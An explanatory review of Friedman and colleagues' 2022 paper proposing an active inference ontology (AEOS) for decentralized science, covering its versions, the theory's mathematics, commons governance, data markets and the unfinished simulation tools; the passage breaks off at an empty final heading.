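# Daniel Ari Friedman's Active Inference Ontology Paper and the Epistemic Commons

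## The 2022 paper and the two ontologies

Decentralized science (DeSci) is a movement to organise research through loosely connected communities, often with blockchain software, instead of relying mostly on universities, funding agencies and publishers. In *An Active Inference Ontology for Decentralized Science*, Friedman, Applegate-Swanson and colleagues (2022) examined the movement using active inference, a theory that models perception, learning and action as the reduction of expected uncertainty under a probabilistic model of the world. They argue that researchers can govern scientific knowledge as a shared resource, an "epistemic commons", and they offer the Active Entity Ontology for Science (AEOS), a scheme for describing who does what in research.

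The "Active Inference Ontology" in the paper's title is AEOS. The title is easy to misread because the group behind the paper had already spent a year on a separate project with the same name, a vocabulary of the theory's own terms.

### Three versions and their authors

*An Active Inference Ontology for Decentralized Science* exists in three versions, all on Zenodo, an open repository where researchers deposit their own files. Zenodo dates the first version to 1 March 2022. Eleven of its thirteen authors gave the Active Inference Lab as an affiliation, and the other two gave only OpSci, a group that works on decentralized science. In the second version, Friedman and colleagues changed only the web address of the AEOS site, because the Lab had become the Active Inference Institute. The second version's file name is dated 20 July 2022, though its Zenodo record still shows 1 March.

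Version 3 is a real revision, with a fourteenth author, Jessica Angeli Balbuena. It was probably uploaded in late December 2022 or early January 2023, judging by its Zenodo deposit number, 7484994, since these numbers rise roughly with time. Knight, Cordes and Friedman (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle & Active Inference*, dated their own deposit 16 December 2022, and its number is slightly lower. A presentation that Friedman (2024), in *Resume*, lists under 2023 has a slightly higher number.

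The revision left AEOS much as it was. Friedman and colleagues added a sentence to the abstract on BOLTS, their abbreviation for the business, operations, legal, technical and social sides of adopting a new system, and moved the discussion of BOLTS from before AEOS to after it. They also softened their criticism of established science. A heading in version 1 set "centralizing institutions against situated sensemaking", in which people who work on a problem choose their own questions, language and methods. In version 3 they changed the heading to credit the same institutions with reducing complexity, although the old wording remains in the table of contents. They also added a sentence to the closing discussion acknowledging that centralized and decentralized science may work side by side without either dominating.

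The paper is best read as a preprint, since no version appears to have gone through peer review. Zenodo labels it a "journal article", but the record names no journal. In November 2024, Friedman's résumé still listed it with only a Zenodo identifier, while his journal papers had their publishers' identifiers.

Friedman is the first author and the person most closely associated with the work, but the contribution statement, which uses a standard list of author roles called CRediT, credits eight others with the original draft: Avel Guénin-Carlut, Amit Kumar Singh, Arhan Choudhury, Jakub Smékal, Siddhant Shrivastava, Shady El Damaty, V. Bleu Knight and RJ Cordes. Friedman shares credit for conceptualization, investigation and visualization, and has sole credit for project administration. All thirteen original authors reviewed and edited the text. Version 3 credits Balbuena only with conceptualization.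 Friedman and colleagues also state that they acquired no funding specifically for the project. The argument and the prose therefore belong to a volunteer collective that Friedman coordinated, and it would be wrong to read every sentence as his personal view.

### Friedman and the Institute

Daniel Ari Friedman came to the subject from the study of ants. He took his doctorate at Stanford in 2019 with a thesis on differences between colonies of the red harvester ant, then was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Davis, until 2023. His résumé also lists membership of a three-person cryptocurrency research group from 2017 to 2019, so the paper's mixture of collective behaviour and blockchains fits his background.

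Aguirre, Boik and colleagues (2023), in *The Active Inference Institute and Active Inference Ecosystem*, trace the Institute to a founding team that published "Active Inference & Behavior Engineering for Teams" in September 2020. Its members were Alexander Vyatkin, Ivan Metelkin, Alexandra Mikhailova, Cordes and Friedman, and all but Mikhailova later co-authored the DeSci paper. The team started the Active Inference Lab in 2021, with livestreams, study groups and early work on the vocabulary. In 2022 the Lab became the Active Inference Institute, a Delaware non-profit whose legal founding members included Friedman and Karl Friston, the neuroscientist most responsible for the theory of active inference. The Institute's first board of directors took office in November 2022, and Friedman became President and Treasurer soon after. In August 2023 the Institute still had a minimal budget and no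 paid staff.

Friedman remains central to the Active Inference Institute. He sits on the ten-member board announced in its *January 2026 Newsletter* (2026), and he signed both that issue and the *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026) as one of two officers.

### Active inference in outline

Active inference starts from a generative model, which Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), in *Five Fristonian Formulae*, describe as a probabilistic account of how unobserved causes influence measurable data. Write η for the hidden causes and s for the sensory data. The model is then a joint probability:

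p(s, η) = p(s | η) p(η)

The factor p(η) is the prior, the probability of each cause before any data arrive, and p(s | η) is the likelihood, the probability of the data given a cause. Suppose a chemist gets an odd reading from an assay. Her generative model consists of three probabilities: 0.1, assigned before the reading, that the reagent is contaminated; 0.8 that a contaminated reagent produces an odd reading; and 0.2 that a clean reagent does.

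The theory also needs a boundary between a system and its surroundings. It divides the variables into external states η (the reagent), sensory states s (the reading), active states a (what the chemist does with her hands) and internal states µ (whatever encodes her beliefs). The sensory and active states together form the Markov blanket, which meets this condition:

p(µ, η | s, a) = p(µ | s, a) p(η | s, a)

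Given the blanket, internal and external states are statistically independent. The chemist can access the reagent only through readings and manipulations. The condition doesn't require a brain, so the theory's proponents apply it to cells and societies as well as to people.

How good are her beliefs? The theory scores them with a quantity called variational free energy. Let q(η) be the probabilities she now assigns to the causes. Then:

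F = D_KL[q(η) ‖ p(η)] − E_q[ln p(s | η)]

The first term, complexity, measures how far the chemist's beliefs have moved from her prior. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The second term, accuracy, is the average log-probability of the data under her current beliefs. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, and lower is better.

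If the chemist ignores the odd reading and keeps her prior, complexity is zero, accuracy is −1.471 and F is 1.471. If she follows Bayes' rule, she raises the probability of contamination to about 0.31. Complexity rises to 0.164, but accuracy improves to −1.183, so F falls to 1.347. No belief can lower F further, because 1.347 is the surprise of the reading, −ln p(s), its negative log-probability under her model. To get below that, she has to act, for instance by opening a fresh bottle and running the assay again. Parr and colleagues describe both options: a system can revise its beliefs to fit the data, or act to bring the data into line with what it believes.

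Planning needs a further step, since nobody can compute the free energy of data that have not yet arrived. For each policy π, meaning a possible course of action, the theory computes an expected free energy, commonly written as:

G(π) = −E_q[D_KL[q(η | s, π) ‖ q(η | π)]] − E_q[ln p(s | C)]

The expectations are taken over the outcomes the policy would probably bring, and C stands for the system's preferences among outcomes. The first expectation is epistemic value, the information about hidden causes that the policy should yield. The second is pragmatic value, how well the policy's outcomes should match those preferences. Both terms are subtracted, so the policy with the lowest G has the highest sum of the two. Testing the reagent on a sample of known composition has high epistemic value while the chemist is unsure about contamination. Once she is certain, she can learn nothing more about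 the reagent from the test, and she chooses what to do next based on her preferences.

Friedman and colleagues apply epistemic and pragmatic value to research. They treat epistemic value as the gain from new findings, and pragmatic value as reward tied to wealth, longevity or status. At the scale of a whole field, they match epistemic value to basic research and pragmatic value to applied work and engineering. Their reading of pragmatic value is narrower than the formula, in which C can represent any preference, including a scientist's preference for results that replicate.

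Applying the theory to a university or a funding agency seems a larger step, because it is unclear what an agency's beliefs would be. The 2022 paper recommends that active inference be "used instrumentally" and takes an entity's internal states to reflect an observer's model of that entity. On this reading, the description only has to be useful, even if the university has no beliefs. Its usefulness depends on someone writing down preferences and likelihoods for a real institution, as the chemist's example does for one reagent. The paper leaves most of that to future work.

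### Two things called an ontology

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. In information science, an ontology is an explicit list of the kinds of things in a domain, with their definitions and the relations between them. An ontology for libraries might contain Reader, Copy and Loan, and state that a loan connects one reader to one copy. Two libraries that adopt it can merge their records without first having to agree on what counts as a loan.

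AEOS does this for research, and some of its entries come from blockchain software because its authors had DeSci in mind. A blockchain is a ledger that many competing computers keep jointly, under rules that let them agree on its contents and make its history extremely hard to alter. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain whose code anyone can read and run but nobody can change. A token is a digital asset, in practice little more than a record of how many units each address holds. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group whose members do the voting but use such software to help enforce their rules for membership, voting and spending.

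AEOS lists actors and objects in science, such as Team, Funding Agency, Grant and Dataset, and the actions that connect them, such as requesting funding. This makes it useful to someone mapping how a grant moves from applicant to funder. The Active Inference Ontology instead lists the concepts of a theory, such as generative model and Markov blanket, and is useful to a student who doesn't understand the phrase "expected free energy".

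The two ontologies also have separate histories. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the Institute's repository for the vocabulary dates from 1 March 2021, exactly a year before version 1 of the paper. The fifth release of the Active Inference Institute's *Active Inference Ontology* (2023), dated 25 May 2023, was still labelled "work in progress". AEOS has its own repository and site. On the site, the Active Inference Institute's *Active Entity Ontology for Science (AEOS)*, the Institute says it details the scheme in the 2022 paper and directs readers elsewhere for a "more general, term-based" resource.

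The two are still linked, since AEOS borrows from active inference the division of an entity into internal, sensory and active states. Friedman and colleagues call all three kinds of state together the "particular" or "autonomous" states of an entity, while Parr and colleagues use "autonomous" only for the internal and active states. A reader who moves between the two texts could easily put the wrong set of variables into a model, an error that a shared vocabulary might help prevent. Aguirre and colleagues give this kind of error as a reason for the Institute's work on an ontology of the theory's terms. They worry that scholars from different fields read the same construct differently, build the misreading into their research and pass it on.

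## Scientific knowledge as a commons

Differences in vocabulary cause some of the misreadings between fields, but Friedman and colleagues also blame the way institutions organise research. Their argument has four premises. First, administrators can manage research only if it is legible to them, meaning that they can record and compare it in standard terms. Second, the demand for legibility distorts the questions researchers ask, the language they use and the rewards they seek. Third, communities that practise situated sensemaking, and so set their own terms, understand their problems better. Fourth, these communities can pool what they learn in an epistemic commons, a web of shared knowledge systems for people with different aims, skills and beliefs. If all four premises hold, science would benefit from becoming less legible to administrators.

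### Legibility and its costs

The idea of legibility comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who summarised it in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound. In his example, people in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Each name tells local people where the road goes. But several nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher needs the state's name for it, Route 77.

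Scott's main example of the harm is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials who wanted revenue measured forests by their timber yield, then replanted them in straight rows of a single species and age, which made the trees easier to count. Yields held steady for nearly a century. Then the trees used up the soil that the old forest had built up, and growth fell steeply.

The forest example also illustrates three views that Friedman and colleagues distinguish. The revenue officials had the "view from above". Villagers who knew which bark made medicine and which branches made fence posts had the "view from the ground", the practical understanding of people who work with a system. An ecologist's account of how underbrush and insects build soil would be the "view from within", an objective description of how a system is organised and what it does. Friedman and colleagues argue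 that relaxing the demands of the view from above would help people develop the other two.

Their example from research is a biologist who studies how a brain protein folds. To win funding, she has to stress the protein's supposed role in curing Alzheimer's disease, though any treatment may be remote. She knows far more about the protein than the administrator does, and he has neither the time nor the incentive to check her claims, so she benefits from exaggerating. If she refuses to exaggerate, she risks her job.

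This is plausible, but the biologist is hypothetical, and Friedman and colleagues don't estimate how often such cases occur. The works they cite on research evaluation mostly concern reproducibility and the excess of positive results. Journals and rival researchers could cause these real failures of incentives even if administrators played no part.

The premise about self-directed communities is even weaker. Friedman and colleagues concede that freedom from administrators doesn't make a community scientific. Their own counterexample is the scholarly guilds of early European academia, which were immune to outside oversight but imposed their ways of thinking on every member.

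The economist Brad DeLong raised a similar problem in his reply to Scott, *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010). Much of the countryside was illegible to the Roman emperor Justinian, and the landlord Flavius Apion had armed men there beat tenants who displeased him. Apion also headed Justinian's bureaucracy. A state can't protect people it can't see, and universities and funders may likewise be unable to protect a junior researcher in a small field run by one powerful figure whom none of them can hold to account.

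### Two meanings of DeSci

Friedman and colleagues call the established arrangement centralized science, or CeSci. In CeSci, governments, foundations, companies and universities can set the rules, goals and terms of other people's research, and they pay for knowledge largely because it serves their own purposes. In decentralized science, or DeSci, methods and norms emerge from within voluntary communities. Friedman and colleagues treat this as a difference of degree and suggest that the two may so far have more in common than not.

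Friedman and colleagues also use "DeSci" more narrowly, for blockchain tools that create markets in data, peer review and intellectual property. The argument from legibility supports self-governing communities but not markets. Scott closed the essay they cite by warning that large-scale capitalism simplifies the world just as states do, except that capitalists need the simplification to be profitable.

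According to the authors, most active DeSci projects in 2022 were building infrastructure, and only a fraction spent their resources on research. The exceptions included VitaDAO and Molecule, which had funded longevity projects. In publishing, ResearchHub paid users in tokens for uploading, discussing and voting on papers, but it ran mostly without blockchain protocols. Ants-Review, a design for paying peer reviewers through smart contracts, lets anyone add money to the fund for reviewing a paper. The software keeps the fund safe, but only one designated approver can judge the reviews and release the money.

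### What there is to govern

Friedman and colleagues define common goods as non-excludable resources, which nobody can be forbidden to use. Excludability is only one of the two criteria in the standard classification. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) sorted goods by how hard it is to exclude people and by how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. Fisheries are common-pool resources because they are hard to close off and easy to deplete. Knowledge is also hard to close off, but use doesn't deplete it, so she listed it as a public good.

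Hess and Ostrom (2007) put journal subscriptions in another category, toll goods, because a publisher can easily exclude people who don't subscribe, but one person's reading doesn't leave less for others. A finding and the article that reports it can therefore be different kinds of good. The paper's definition doesn't allow for this difference. It also conflicts with the authors' worry that patents and other intellectual property rights enclose knowledge, since knowledge couldn't be enclosed if nobody could be forbidden to use it.

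Part of the trouble is that "commons" has several meanings. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, found legal scholars using the word in incompatible senses, including anything people may enjoy without permission. They later defined a commons more loosely, as a resource that a group shares and that is vulnerable to social dilemmas such as free riding. This definition allows for commons with a membership. Hess and Ostrom report that the civic scholar Peter Levine distinguishes a "libertarian" commons, which anyone may use, from an "associational" one, which may be open only to members. An associational epistemic commons could restrict access and still be a commons.

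If use doesn't deplete knowledge, it is not obvious why it needs governing. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, objects to a "mistaken analogy between knowledge and physical goods", and he is right about ideas. But Levine, following Hess and Ostrom, separates ideas from artifacts, such as articles and databases, and from facilities, such as libraries, laboratories and computers. Facilities can usually be overused, since two teams can't book the same hour on a microscope. Peer reviewers' time is also limited.

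Reading doesn't use up artifacts, but people can pollute a collection of them with unreliable results and inflated claims, which waste later readers' time. Friedman and colleagues list the ratio of signal to noise among DeSci's open questions. Artifacts can also be lost. Hess and Ostrom point out that printed journals were robust because many libraries held copies, whereas a licensed digital journal depends on its publisher. The 2022 paper suggests storage networks such as IPFS, which computes each file's address from its contents, so any change to the file changes the address. This lets readers detect alterations, but it doesn't guarantee that a file survives, because somebody still has to keep a copy and pay for the storage.

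Friedman and colleagues give five rough steps for governing a commons:

1. Define a problem unambiguously.
2. Build a community of stakeholders willing to help solve it.
3. Set up a way of making decisions in which all members take part as equals.
4. Agree on rules, open to revision, that fairly reward cooperation.
5. Repeat these steps at a larger scale when the whole community faces a problem that needs governing.

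Ostrom had already identified eight design principles found in most long-lasting institutions for common-pool resources and missing from failed ones. Her principles and the five steps both let members shape the rules and build governance in layers. The five steps leave out four of her principles: monitoring of members, graduated sanctions, cheap ways to settle disputes, and respect from outside authorities for the community's right to make its own rules. They also say little about the community's boundaries.

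Monitoring is the most serious omission, because everyone would rather leave it to someone else. In their 2003 article, Hess and Ostrom explain that making rules and enforcing them each create a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they helped. A research community could complete all five steps and still have nobody checking the data.

Software can do some of the checking. Filecoin, a storage network that Friedman and colleagues describe, pays a computer for storing data only if it supplies cryptographic proof of having done so, and cuts its deposit if the proof fails. No comparable proof can establish that someone ran an experiment carefully, and Friedman and colleagues say that smart contracts can enforce little outside the digital world. Still, Hess and Ostrom caution that the eight principles came from small, homogeneous systems and may not apply to knowledge, so the plan's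 omissions don't prove that it would fail.

### Selling access to data

The paper's most detailed proposal is a data market that uses datatokens, which the Ocean project pioneered. Whoever holds a dataset's token can use the dataset, either by receiving a copy or by having the provider run a computation on it. Other people can "stake" money on a dataset, locking up funds to signal support, and earn a share of the fees when it sells. Friedman and colleagues expect this market to reward researchers for archiving their data, encourage sellers to use compatible formats, and bring company money into academic laboratories.

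Charging for access excludes people who don't pay, so a dataset sold this way is a toll good and, by the paper's definition, not part of a commons. One design described in the paper reduces this exclusion. A community treasury gives research teams tokens to spend on other researchers' data and papers, and collects a fee on each transaction. For the funded teams, this works much like Levine's associational commons, but outsiders still have to pay for access.

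The market may also reward the wrong data. Stakers earn more when a dataset sells more, whether or not it is accurate. Friedman and colleagues concede that the funding benefits may not extend to data with only epistemic value, which is the kind that basic research produces. In that case, the biologist in their example would still have to talk about Alzheimer's disease to attract buyers.

They also hope machines would use the market. Hiroaki Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge calls for highly autonomous AI systems that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and the authors argue that well-labelled data in standard formats would help. A free archive with the same labels and formats would help just as much. The case for a market therefore depends on whether payment would persuade researchers to prepare data that they now don't share.

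The authors also warn that in a market where investments multiply, wealth concentrates in a few hands even without scheming or secret information. They argue that the rich can then acquire dependents and bend the rules, resulting in a "feudal-like economy" similar to that of Apion's estates. A token that trades freely attracts speculation and hoarding, so its price swings too much for it to serve as money, but one cut off from the ordinary economy can't be used to buy food or pay rent.

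Friedman and colleagues reply that markets can help but aren't enough. Tokens could record work that usually goes unnoticed, and trade could connect researchers who have no institution in common. But a blockchain only makes it hard to break the rules written into it, and people also need the means to do research. They suggest that a radical shift to DeSci would probably need wider reforms, such as a universal basic income. They set these reforms aside as beyond the power of existing DeSci communities and recommend practical steps those communities can take now. Many of these steps involve tokens and markets, the part of DeSci they trust least.

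### Local languages and a common one

Situated sensemaking lets each community choose its own terms. But Friedman and colleagues also complain that researchers and administrators lack a common language, and want communities to develop "unifying languages". A language that unifies many fields has to standardise something, and they criticise institutions for standardising.

They answer that adoption would be voluntary. A community that can't compel anyone to join has to attract people, so it has a reason to make its work understandable to outsiders. The paper gives the example of BIDS, a shared format for brain-scan data that has cut the time researchers spend reorganising datasets and made it easier for laboratories to work together. Replying to Scott in the same issue of Cato Unbound, Donald Boudreaux argued more generally that widely legible information helps people collaborate over long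 distances and exchange ideas. Legibility to one's peers can be very useful, even if legibility to administrators does harm.

Voluntary standards can still crowd out local ones. People in Durham kept talking about the Guilford Road after it officially became Route 77, but Scott observes that official names often supersede local ones, which people then use for fewer and fewer purposes. A researcher may likewise be free to ignore a shared vocabulary and still find that editors, database curators and colleagues all expect it.

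Friedman and colleagues offer Wikipedia as proof that a standardised, open system can run on voluntary cooperation. It does show that volunteers can agree on common rules at a very large scale without tokens. But Wikipedia bars original research. Its editors summarise published work, so they can settle many disputes by pointing to a source, while scientists at the edge of a field have to argue about whether the source is right. Friedman and colleagues accept that nothing comparable yet exists for organising scientific work.

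### BOLTS and the bar code

A better system can also fail because it doesn't fit the systems already in use. Friedman and colleagues examine this with BOLTS, their five-part breakdown of adoption, and illustrate it with the bar code. Inventors conceived the bar code in the mid-twentieth century, but it took about 25 years to catch on in a single market segment, and by 2004 only around 80 to 90 per cent of the top 500 American companies had adopted it.

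| Side of adoption | Obstacle for the bar code | Obstacle for DeSci |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Few payment systems were compatible with it | Funders want to compare cost, progress and likely impact |
| Operations | Few inventory systems were compatible with it | Automatic records have to meet funders' documentation rules |
| Legal | Product codes had to fit regulations and contracts | Funders need legal recourse, even when a team's membership changes |
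| Technical | Early adopters risked backing a standard that would become obsolete | Software has to satisfy the operational and legal requirements |
| Social | Shoppers feared pricing errors, and companies worried about packaging | Officials have settled habits and expect oversight |

Friedman and colleagues consider the legal obstacle decisive. Most research money passes through large organisations, which can't fund a DeSci team, however cheap or fast, if they have no recourse when things go wrong. They suggest that a team could begin by making someone responsible for directly overseeing the others and reporting to funders.

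That advice brings back the view from above. A bar code lets a distant office count stock without knowing anything else about it, and the authors ask DeSci teams to become legible to funders in a similar way. The two positions are compatible if funders check only where the money went and leave the questions and methods to the researchers. But the authors also want funders to be able to track progress and potential impact, and their biologist promised a cure because a funder was interested in impact.

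### Science as collective inference

Friedman and colleagues describe science in terms of active inference. Scientists read what others have left in a shared environment, revise their beliefs, and add their own papers and data, much as ants coordinate by leaving trails. Institutions do something similar at a larger scale.

Other papers apply the same theory to science but are less concerned with reforming it. *Distributed Science* describes research as a search for evidence at many scales. It aims to provide a computational framework for how individual thinking gives rise to the scientific system and how shared values and technology in turn guide individuals. *Aligning the free-energy principle with Peirce's logic of science* uses active inference to support the philosopher Charles S. Peirce's account of how inquiry corrects its errors and saves effort. Peirce divided scientific method into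 abduction (proposing a hypothesis), deduction and induction. *Flocking Together* (Davoody Beni, 2026, *Erkenntnis*) defends Alexander Bird's theory of scientific inference and his view that science is a form of social knowing.

These accounts make it more reasonable to treat a research community as something that learns, which is an assumption behind the idea of an epistemic commons. They give no reason to prefer DeSci. A national funding agency with fixed forms and a ten-year plan is also reducing its uncertainty, and active inference describes it as easily as it describes a DAO. Favouring one over the other would require modelling both and comparing what their members learn.

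## AEOS, the paper's model of who does what in research

A modeller who wants to compare a funding agency with a DAO first has to decide what each consists of and what it can do. Friedman and colleagues offer AEOS as a vocabulary for this and invite other researchers to extend it. The 2022 paper reports no simulation, dataset or user test, so readers can judge AEOS only as a design.

### Entities, roles and actions

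AEOS has two classes of entity. Active entities, such as humans, teams, universities, DAOs and computer systems, choose actions and carry them out. Informational entities, such as papers, datasets, code and blockchains, contain information that active entities use or change. Money and ordinary tokens are also informational entities, called "fungible assets" because one unit is as good as another. A "grant" in AEOS is the application a team writes, and the money is a separate entity.

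Active entities can contain other active entities. A university consists of departments, which consist of laboratories, which consist of people, and a modeller can treat any of these as the actor. AEOS has no rule for choosing among them, so one modeller might attribute a hiring decision to a laboratory and another to the professor who runs it.

Every entity has the internal, sensory and active states of active inference. For a funding agency, a modeller might count incoming applications as sensory states, payments as active states and the agency's opinion of each applicant as an internal state.

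An entity's affordances, the actions open to it, depend on its type, its role and the setting. In the paper's example, a human with the role of administrator may be able to modify a particular file. Friedman and colleagues took this approach from systems engineering. Since roles are separate from types, a private donor, a government agency and a DAO can all have the role of "funding provider".

Friedman and colleagues also sort research activities into six "areas of concern": funding, communication, cryptographic relationships, scientific review, research and analysis, and publishing. For each area they write short descriptions, or "motifs", one for CeSci and one for DeSci, using AEOS terms as the nouns and verbs. The Active Inference Institute presents the same motifs in an interactive table on the AEOS site.

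### A grant application in two steps

The funding motifs have two time steps:

| Time step | With a funding agency | With a DAO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team publishes a grant application and requests funding. The agency assesses the application scientifically. | The team publishes a grant application and requests funding. The DAO assesses the application scientifically. |
| 2 | The agency provides an opportunity and constraints for the researcher, and sends the team a fungible asset. | The DAO "engages in governance" regarding the application, and sends the team a fungible asset. |

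In the first step, only the funder changes. In the second, both funders pay the team, but the agency also sets constraints while the DAO makes some form of collective decision. This contrast is largely due to the choice of words, since agencies also convene panels that vote, and DAOs can also attach conditions to their money. Friedman and colleagues describe one such design, the DAICO, which locks investors' money in a smart contract that the investors govern. They suggest combining it with a roadmap of agreed targets.

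Neither motif includes a refusal or a negotiation. Joshi and Choudhury (2022), in *Blockchain-Based Decentralized Knowledge Marketplace Using Active Inference*, divide a similar exchange into four phases, in which the parties learn what is on offer, specify what they want, negotiate a contract, and settle payment and ownership. A modeller could add these phases to AEOS but would have to define new affordances for most of them.

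The scientific review motifs differ much more. In the CeSci version, an investigator pays a journal to publish her paper, and the journal asks other investigators to review it. The DeSci version has no reviewers, and she publishes a preprint and receives money based on how much people use it.

Use is a poor guide to accuracy here, as sales are in the data market, but AEOS could describe a better arrangement. In Ants-Review, a human approver would "scientifically assess" each review and send the reviewer a fungible asset.

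The research and analysis motifs are almost identical. In both, investigators create a knowledge artifact, assess it and publish it, either in a laboratory team or in a DAO's community. The motifs don't show who chose the question or the method, although in the paper's argument that choice separates situated sensemaking from centralized research.

### How entities connect online

Friedman and colleagues add the rule that, in online settings, active entities always interact through informational entities, and vice versa. For example, two people talk by changing something both can read, and two databases can exchange records only if a computer system transfers the records. In a network diagram of these interactions, every line would join an active entity to an informational one.

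The funding motifs partly follow the rule, since the application and the money both pass between the team and the funder. But "requests funding from" links the team to the funder directly. The communication motifs are harder to fit. In the CeSci version a university communicates with a laboratory, and in the DeSci version one human communicates with another. In both versions the communication goes through a computer system, which AEOS classes as active. To satisfy the rule, the modeller has to add the message itself, so that the sender writes a message, the computer system copies it, and the recipient reads the copy. This extra detail is useful because it shows that whoever runs the computer system may be able to read or delete the message.

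Friedman and colleagues suggest that developers could represent such a network as a factor graph, on which algorithms calculate probabilities by passing numerical messages between nodes. A factor graph also has two classes of node, but they are variables and the mathematical functions that relate them. Before a dataset can fit into the graph, someone has to decide which variable it represents and how that variable depends on the others.

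### How a team would choose an action

The paper models an active entity's decisions as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent can't see the state of the world directly and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent infers the state from its observations, then selects a policy based on its affordances and preferences. Expected free energy is the usual standard for this choice in active inference, though the paper doesn't name it. Boik (2024), in *CogNarr Ecosystem*, summarises the process as a cycle of predicting, acting, sensing and learning.

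Active Blockference, a software package that members of the group began after conceiving AEOS, makes the requirements more concrete. According to the project's instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *ActiveBlockference*, an agent needs four arrays of numbers:

- **A** relates hidden states to observations.
- **B** gives the effect of each action on the hidden states.
- **C** holds the agent's preferences among observations.
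- **D** holds its beliefs about the hidden states at the start.

Suppose a team has a new method and doesn't know whether it is sound. The team can apply to a funding agency or a DAO. The numbers that follow are invented.

The team starts with a 0.5 probability that the method is sound, which is D. The agency's experts fund a sound method with probability 0.8 and a flawed one with probability 0.1. The DAO's voters can't tell the difference and fund either with probability 0.6. These funding probabilities make up A. B records that applying determines which funder will reply but doesn't change the method. C contains the team's preferences, 0.8 for an award and 0.2 for a refusal.

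The agency will make an award with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. An award would raise the team's confidence in its method to 0.89, and a refusal would lower it to 0.18. On average, the agency's reply should yield 0.28 units of information about the method, while the DAO's reply would yield none.

For the agency, pragmatic value is 0.45 ln 0.8 + 0.55 ln 0.2 = −0.99, and for the DAO it is 0.6 ln 0.8 + 0.4 ln 0.2 = −0.78. The two actions therefore compare as follows, with G as the expected free energy:

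| Action | Chance of an award | Epistemic value | Pragmatic value | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply to the agency | 0.45 | 0.28 | −0.99 | 0.71 |
| Apply to the DAO | 0.60 | 0 | −0.78 | 0.78 |

The team leans towards the agency, despite the lower chance of money, because it would learn more from the reply. The procedure in the Active Blockference instructions gives each action a probability proportional to e^(−G) and draws one at random, so this team would apply to the agency about 52 per cent of the time.

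If the team were about to run out of money, its preferences might be 0.95 for an award and 0.05 for a refusal. G would then be 1.40 for the agency and 1.23 for the DAO, so the team would lean towards the DAO.

AEOS supplies the team, the two funders, the application and the action "requests funding from", but not the probabilities or preferences that decided the result. It also doesn't specify what the team can observe. For example, the funding motifs include no way for the team to learn that a funder has turned it down.

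A modeller could estimate some of these numbers from an agency's past decisions. A team's preferences are harder to establish because its members may disagree. A researcher whose contract ends in three months may want the award much more than her supervisor does, yet AEOS lets a modeller treat the team as one entity with one generative model. Boik proposes CogNarr, software for a related problem, which would record each member's beliefs and expectations as an explicit model and share it with the group. He describes the design as incomplete.

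### Hard cases for the two classes

Friedman and colleagues give informational entities the full set of states, including active ones, but also describe them as "solely acted upon". This seems hard to reconcile with a dataset having active states. The paper's definition of active states as "outgoing statistical dependencies" could resolve the conflict. A dataset has these because its readers' beliefs depend on its contents, even though it never chooses anything. The difference between the classes would then be that only active entities select policies, and the paper would have to drop the phrase "solely acted upon".

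Software is also hard to classify. AEOS lists code as informational, but Friedman and colleagues say a program may "display agentic qualities" when an organisation or computer system uses it. The simplest solution is to treat the stored program as informational and the computer running it as active.

This solution also helps with DAOs, which AEOS lists as active. In one motif, a research team transfers intellectual property to a DAO's cryptographic identity, "that is a Smart Contract". In *Active Blockference*, a crowdfunding appeal, the Active Inference Institute calls a smart contract "an informational agent with predefined affordances", which puts it in both classes.

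A modeller could instead separate the members who vote, the contract that contains the rules and the computers that run it. If a bug in the contract sent a team money that no member meant to send, a model that treats the DAO as a single entity would show the DAO paying the team. With the parts separated, the model could show that the computers followed the contract and that nobody chose the payment, which a funder seeking legal recourse would need to know.

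The paper's examples of entities don't include an AI agent, although its authors expect humans and machines to trade in the same data markets. A file containing an AI model's parameters would be an informational entity, like other code. A running system that reads papers, chooses the next experiment and orders the materials fits the definition of an active entity, and "Computer System" is the closest type. If a laboratory runs fifty copies of this system on fifty projects, each copy has its own inputs and outputs, so the modeller could count fifty active entities that use one informational entity.

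Roles are harder to settle. AEOS doesn't prevent a modeller from making an AI agent a "research investigator". If a modeller does this, the journal in the CeSci review motif has to send the agent's paper to "other" investigators. AEOS has no way to decide whether a second copy of the same model counts as another investigator, though the two copies would probably miss many of the same problems.

### What the group built next

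Friedman and colleagues planned to turn AEOS into a model people could run. Active Blockference, the part of this plan that exists, implements active inference agents in cadCAD, a Python package for simulating complex systems. Its example notebooks simulate agents that move around a grid in search of a preferred location, but don't include grants, journals or DAOs. Ecosyste.ms counts 127 changes to the code, 109 of them by Jakub Smékal, and its latest record shows no update for over two years.

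In its crowdfunding appeal, the Active Inference Institute said the package simulated a single agent, but even the simplest AEOS funding motif needs a team and a funder. The application is dated 18 April 2023 on Gitcoin's page for the project, *Active Blockference* (2024). More than a year after the paper appeared, the project's first next step was still to specify the entity types involved in DeSci using AEOS. The fifth was a row of question marks, and the sixth was to create an epistemic commons "that works for everybody". The appeal raised $84.53 from five people and $35.16 in matching funds for an all-volunteer team, which may help explain the slow progress.

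The 2022 paper also proposed DeSciCAD, a graphical design tool. A user would pick entities, assign them roles, connect them with affordances and run a simulation to find settings that worked well. The group doesn't appear to have built the tool, which would have needed a way for users to enter the probabilities and preferences that AEOS leaves out. Friedman and colleagues separately proposed using AEOS to model gaps in incentives, such as how to get researchers to publish data even if they don't publish the paper. Modeling those gaps would require the same probabilities and preferences.

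In August 2023, Aguirre and colleagues suggested extending AEOS to sensemaking in general and named SUMO, a general-purpose ontology, as the most promising foundation. They also hoped to simulate groups of agents in Active Blockference, so that organisations could anticipate breakdowns in communication. There is little sign that this work went ahead. Ecosyste.ms' *Active Entity Ontology for Science* dates the last update of the AEOS repository to 22 August 2022, a year before the proposal. The AEOS site now links to version 3 of the paper, so the Institute did change it after that date, but the page still describes simulations as something the Institute "looks forward" to.

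### Use outside the group

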